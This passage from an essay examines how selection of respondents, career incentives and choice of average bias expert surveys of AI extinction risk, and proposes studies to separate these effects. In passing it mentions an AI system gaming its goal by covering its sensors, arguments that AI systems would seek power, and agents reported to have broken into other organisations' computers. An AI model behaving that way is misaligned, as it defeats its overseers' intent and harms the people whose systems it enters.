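The average therefore converts back to 5%. The errors cancel because a safety researcher's error is about three times as large as an industry researcher's, and this sample happens to contain three industry researchers for every safety researcher. The median is also 5%, because the middle answers come from the sixty unbiased experts.

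But the arithmetic mean of the same answers is 6.3%. It depends on differences in percentage points, and a safety researcher's 25% is 20 points above 5%, while an industry researcher's 2.8% is only 2.2 points below it. Offsetting one safety researcher would therefore take about nine industry researchers. Even if all thirty industry researchers answered zero, the mean would be 5.5%, because nobody can understate a 5% risk by more than 5 points.

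The table keeps each group's answer the same and changes only where the pollster finds the 100 experts.

| Place | Safety | Industry | Others | Median | Mean log-odds, as a probability | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI conference | 10 | 30 | 60 | 5% | 5% | 6.3% |
| Applied AI conference | 10 | 45 | 45 | 5% | 4.6% | 6.0% |
| Trade fair | 5 | 60 | 35 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
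| Safety workshop | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 13% | 16.8% |

The median, the mean log-odds and the arithmetic mean are all too low at the trade fair and too high at the safety workshop. At the applied conference, the same answers give a median that is right, a mean log-odds that is too low and an arithmetic mean that is too high. Anyone who claims that surveys of AI experts overstate or understate the risk therefore has to specify which survey and which average they mean.

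The results of real surveys also depend heavily on who takes part. Two older anonymous surveys of people working on AI's long-term risks found medians of 30% and 10%. In the survey with the higher median, MIRI's staff made up about 19% of the respondents who named an employer. They gave a mean of 80%, while people who named other employers averaged about 28%. MIRI's staff made up only 2% of the respondents who named an employer in the other survey. The questions also differed, and the survey with the lower median offered a list of answers that included 14 options below 10%, which may have encouraged low answers.

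The model is simpler than any real survey. Some people, such as Evan Hubinger, belong to both groups. If the two shifts added together, someone in both would answer about 15%. The model also treats the safety researchers' extra worry as a mistake, but they might know more than the others.

### Choosing an average

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the ten safety researchers at the general conference said 99% instead of 25%, the median would stay at 5%, while the mean log-odds would give 8.5% and the arithmetic mean 13.7%. But the median doesn't limit the effect of bias once a biased group makes up more than half of the sample, as it does at the trade fair.

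Whether to average experts' probabilities or their log-odds depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is exactly right and nobody knows which, the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, so 5.5% is the correct answer. If both experts are making noisy guesses at the same number, and are as likely to double the true odds as to halve them, averaging log-odds makes more sense.

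People who favour log-odds also cite the method's good record on large collections of ordinary forecasts. That record is weaker evidence here, because a method that works well when errors are random may still fail when a whole group errs in the same direction.

Averaging log-odds also causes trouble when someone answers 0%, as some AI researchers do. A single zero would make the pooled estimate zero, so the pollster has to replace it with a small number. If ten of 100 people answer zero, replacing their answers with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% halves the pooled odds, which is a larger change than the industry researchers cause anywhere in the table.

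### A 3% camp and a 30% camp

One commenter on an effective altruism forum sorted published estimates of AI risk into two groups. The estimates near 3% included a 2008 survey, a careers charity's figure and a grantmaker's 2016 estimate, while those near 30% came from AI safety researchers. The commenter thought the gap matched each group's apparent bias, with the first group giving low estimates to protect the credibility of their name or field, and the safety researchers having chosen their field because they were already severely concerned.

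Both biases are plausible, but they would explain a gap between 0.1% and 5%, or between 20% and 80%, just as well. We also don't know how much each contributes. The unbiased estimate is 3% if selection explains the whole gap, 30% if concern for credibility does, and about 10% if each explains half of the gap in log-odds. It could lie outside that range if something else has pushed both camps in the same direction.

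Some of the gap may reflect when the estimates were made rather than bias. The commenter noted that concern had grown as deep learning progressed, and several of the low estimates were years older than the high ones. Most of the people near 3% also didn't work for companies that build AI, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of wanting to sound respectable than about the effect of pay or shares.

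### Using the gap to limit the bias

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests a way to put an upper limit on the effect of selection. It covers forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, not forecasts of catastrophe. Researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Selection probably explains part of this gap, and expertise and wishful thinking might explain some of the rest. AI Impacts sees few reasons to expect effects in the opposite direction, so it concludes that selection has probably moved the forecasts by no more than this two-decade gap.

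Sorting people into jobs by their opinions biases an average if some groups then give their opinions more often than others. As AI Impacts points out, the sorting alone doesn't bias it. In an earlier example, twenty graduates who put the risk at 30% went into safety research and eighty who put it at 5% built products. The mean for all 100 is 10%, but a survey that reaches all the safety researchers and only twenty of the builders has a mean of 17.5%.

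In the same example, the gap between the two groups can serve as an upper limit on how far the safety researchers are above the mean for all 100 graduates. The gap is 25 points, but the safety researchers are only 20 points above that mean. The other 5 points arise because the builders' average fell when the worried graduates went elsewhere. Safety researchers therefore look more unusual than they are when the comparison group has lost its most worried members.

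For catastrophe, the method puts a fairly modest limit on the effect of selection. The safety leaders' median of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and AI researchers' latest median of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If the differences in dates and questions don't matter, selection would have multiplied the safety leaders' odds by at most three.

But the method fails if something pushes the selected group's estimates the other way. Suppose selection multiplies safety researchers' odds by six, and their knowledge of technical progress then halves those odds. The gap would be a factor of three, half the true effect of selection. Career pressure on safety researchers who work inside companies could hide part of the effect in the same way. The method also misses any bias that both groups share, such as a tendency for worried people in every job to answer surveys more often.

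Using the gap between two groups' medians as a limit on bias would work worst for industry and academia, whose medians were equal in 2023. A gap of zero would imply that working in industry has no effect, although the medians can be equal even when the effect is moderate. The gap is a reasonable limit only when there is little reason to expect opposing biases, and there is plenty of reason to expect them in catastrophe estimates.

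### David Thorstad's case that estimates run high

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the best-known estimates of existential risk are far too high. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk this century at 1 in 6. In Pierson and Gibert's interview *David Thorstad*, Thorstad is reluctant to give a number but, if pressed, would go a couple of orders of magnitude lower, or roughly 1 in 600.

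One of Thorstad's reasons is that people who worry about extinction have increasingly focused on the risks that are hardest to study, a pattern Thorstad calls "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers examined asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war and found it hard to see how any of them would kill everyone. Thorstad argues that these results should have lowered estimates of the total risk and made people more skeptical of the remaining candidates. Instead, many people kept their estimates of the total high and attributed more of it to AI and engineered pandemics.

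Suppose someone suspects five threats and gives each a 2% chance of ending humanity, for a total of about 10%. Careful study then rules out four of them, leaving only AI. The total should fall to about 2%, and perhaps lower, because being wrong about four threats is a reason to doubt the fifth. Someone who still puts the total at 10% and attributes it all to AI has made the mistake Thorstad describes.

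A rise in relative concern about AI doesn't prove that anyone made this mistake, though. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, also noticed that concern about a risk tends to track how hard it is to analyse. But he thinks it can be reasonable to give a new and alarming threat about a 10% chance of causing existential catastrophe by default. If such guesses are accurate on average, researchers will eventually rule out about nine of every ten threats, and the ones nobody yet understands will still be at 10%. Concern would then track difficulty of analysis even without any bias. Thorstad's objection applies to people who refused to lower their total risk estimate.

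Choosing which threat to worry about can raise estimates too. Suppose twenty threats are equally unlikely, and a researcher's guess about each is wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The threat the researcher ranks highest will probably be one they overestimated by a lot. This could affect someone who chose a career in AI safety after ranking many dangers, but it matters less for a machine learning researcher who happened to get a survey about AI.

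Thorstad also told Pierson and Gibert that averaging exaggerates tiny risks. If nine forecasters say 0.01% and one says 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, a hundred times what nearly everyone believes. But the median is 0.01%, and averaging log-odds gives about 0.02%. Thorstad's objection is therefore a good one against arithmetic means, but not against AI Impacts' median of 10%, which a handful of very worried people could not have produced. Thorstad would also reject the median, because the answers vary so widely that they probably reflect little knowledge. But wide variation alone is no reason to think the median is too high rather than too low.

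Thorstad's most detailed argument is about whether AI systems would seek power in a way that leads to catastrophe. Many safety researchers believe that power helps an AI system achieve almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

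Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show this. Some rely on systems that learned the wrong goal, such as one that was supposed to water tomatoes but put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. He answers that modern language models understand human values much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

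Other arguments rely on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it shows that if you rearrange the values an agent places on outcomes, most arrangements favour keeping options open over being shut down. Thorstad compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Three-quarters of the arrangements make one of the crimes the most attractive option, but that doesn't make a decent person 75% likely to commit one.

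These are good objections to treating the arguments as proofs, but they don't show that the risk is low, since a conclusion can be true even when the usual arguments for it are incomplete. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a model can describe the right behaviour in conversation and then behave badly as an agent. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Thorstad could fairly reply that this is still very far from disempowering humanity.

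If Thorstad is right, a safety researcher who estimates 25% because of the argument about power should lower that figure. But most of the AI experts Field surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence, which that argument relies on, so their estimates can't depend on knowing the theory. Thorstad's case supports an upward bias among people who study existential risk, but has little bearing on whether industry researchers' estimates are too low.

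### Why opposite biases are little comfort

Suppose a survey's mean log-odds converts to 5%, and you think selection has raised it by between 0 and 0.4. If that is the only bias, the unbiased estimate lies between 3.4% and 5%. You then learn that incentives in industry have lowered the mean, also by between 0 and 0.4. The range becomes 3.4% to 7.3%.

Learning about the second bias improves the best guess by moving it back towards 5%, but it also makes the guess less certain. If every size within each range is equally likely and the two biases are unrelated, there is only about a 23% chance that they cancel to within 0.05, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

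Nothing keeps the two biases in balance. If a company doubles its share awards, safety researchers elsewhere don't become more worried, and a new safety conference can add fifty alarmed people to a survey without making anyone in industry more reluctant to speak. Even if the biases cancelled exactly in one survey, they might not in the next, because the mix of respondents would be different.

A larger survey wouldn't solve the problem, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that respondents share. Reporting each group separately would help more. A pollster who knew that safety researchers were 2% of the field but 10% of respondents could also give their answers less weight. This would correct the mix of respondents, but not the effect of incentives on industry researchers' answers.

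*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but points out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Its conclusion that policy shouldn't be based on such probabilities seems too strong as a general rule. If a precaution is justified at a risk of 3.4%, a government can adopt it without knowing whether the right figure is 5% or 7.3%, though the estimate can't settle whether to adopt a precaution that is justified only above 5%.

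### Studies that could separate the effects

The most informative studies would follow people whose incentives change while little else does. A pollster could ask doctoral students every year, including after they find jobs, to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the students who stay at universities say 5% throughout, while those who join AI companies say 4% as students and 2.8% three years into the job. About two-fifths of the final gap in log-odds reflects who chose to work at AI companies, because it existed before they joined, and the rest developed afterward.

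The same study would also follow students who later become safety researchers. If they already said 25% as students, selection would explain their high estimates. If they said 12% as students and raised their estimate to 25% only after joining a safety charity, their reading, colleagues or new incentives must have made a large difference.

Estimates from people who leave companies are harder to interpret, because many leave when they become more worried. Layoffs would provide a fairer test, since employees don't choose when they happen. If estimates jumped from 3% to 6% within a month of a layoff, the employees had probably been understating the risk. A slow rise over two years would suggest that the job had shaped their beliefs, as it did Carla's. Some might also give higher estimates because they were angry at their old employer. The pollster could check for this by comparing them with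 people laid off at the same time who went straight to another AI company. Those people would be just as angry but would have much the same incentives as before.

Randomly assigning anonymity would measure understatement more directly. Researchers would first agree to take part whether or not their names were published. The pollster would then tell a randomly chosen half, before they answered, that it would publish their names. Without the initial agreement, worried employees might drop out only if they were assigned to be named. If industry researchers' median estimate was 5% when anonymous and 3% when named, publicity would be the likely reason. The study might still miss much of the effect, because the most frightened employees would refuse to take part.

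Safety researchers might give higher estimates in public if they expect their audience to admire concern, but some might give lower ones. One participant in a forum discussion recalled unintentionally quoting unusually low probabilities of rapid AI progress to people who might find high ones off-putting. Randomly assigning anonymity could reveal this kind of accidental understatement, but not a sincere bias like Carla's.

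A pollster could also use vesting dates as a test, by choosing invitation dates at random and comparing employees who answer a month before their first shares vest with those who answer a month after. If risk estimates rise just after the date, fear of losing the shares was probably holding them down. The first vesting date is the most useful because later shares often vest in small monthly amounts. The pollster would also have to keep surveying people who resign, since the most worried employees might leave once their shares vest and drop out of the sample.

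At a company that hires 200 people a month, roughly Anthropic's recent rate of growth, this test would get about 20 answers a month on each side of the vesting date if 10% responded. Collecting 390 on each side, enough to detect a fairly large difference, would take about 20 months. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out financial bias, because vesting removes only the risk of forfeiting the shares, and employees still want a high share price afterward. Vesting might also affect what employees post in public more than what they tell a pollster anonymously.

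None of these studies would show whether worried people are more likely to answer. Suppose 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If people who believe this are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share is about 18%. If they are 1.5 times as likely, it is about 31%. One commenter on the 2023 AI Impacts survey found the smaller bias more believable, partly because the invitation was vague.

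Paying people was meant partly to reduce this bias by making money a stronger motive than the wish to express an opinion. But *How bad a future do ML researchers expect* expresses doubt that the payment changed the response rate much. A pollster might learn more by choosing 200 non-respondents at random and telephoning them until most had answered. If their median was 4%, compared with 10% for the original respondents, the survey would have overstated concern considerably.

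A pollster could also use forecasts of nearer events to correct a catastrophe estimate. Suppose a company's engineers give an average probability of 20% to a long list of possible safety incidents, and 28% of those incidents occur within a year. In log-odds, their forecasts were about 0.44 too low. Adding 0.44 to the log-odds of a 2.8% catastrophe estimate would raise the estimate to about 4.3%.

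Thorstad doubts that skill at forecasting the next year carries over to questions about humanity's long-term survival, and a bias measured on short-term forecasts might not carry over either. Engineers could easily be more biased about extinction than about next year's incidents, because only a bad forecast about the incidents will ever embarrass them.
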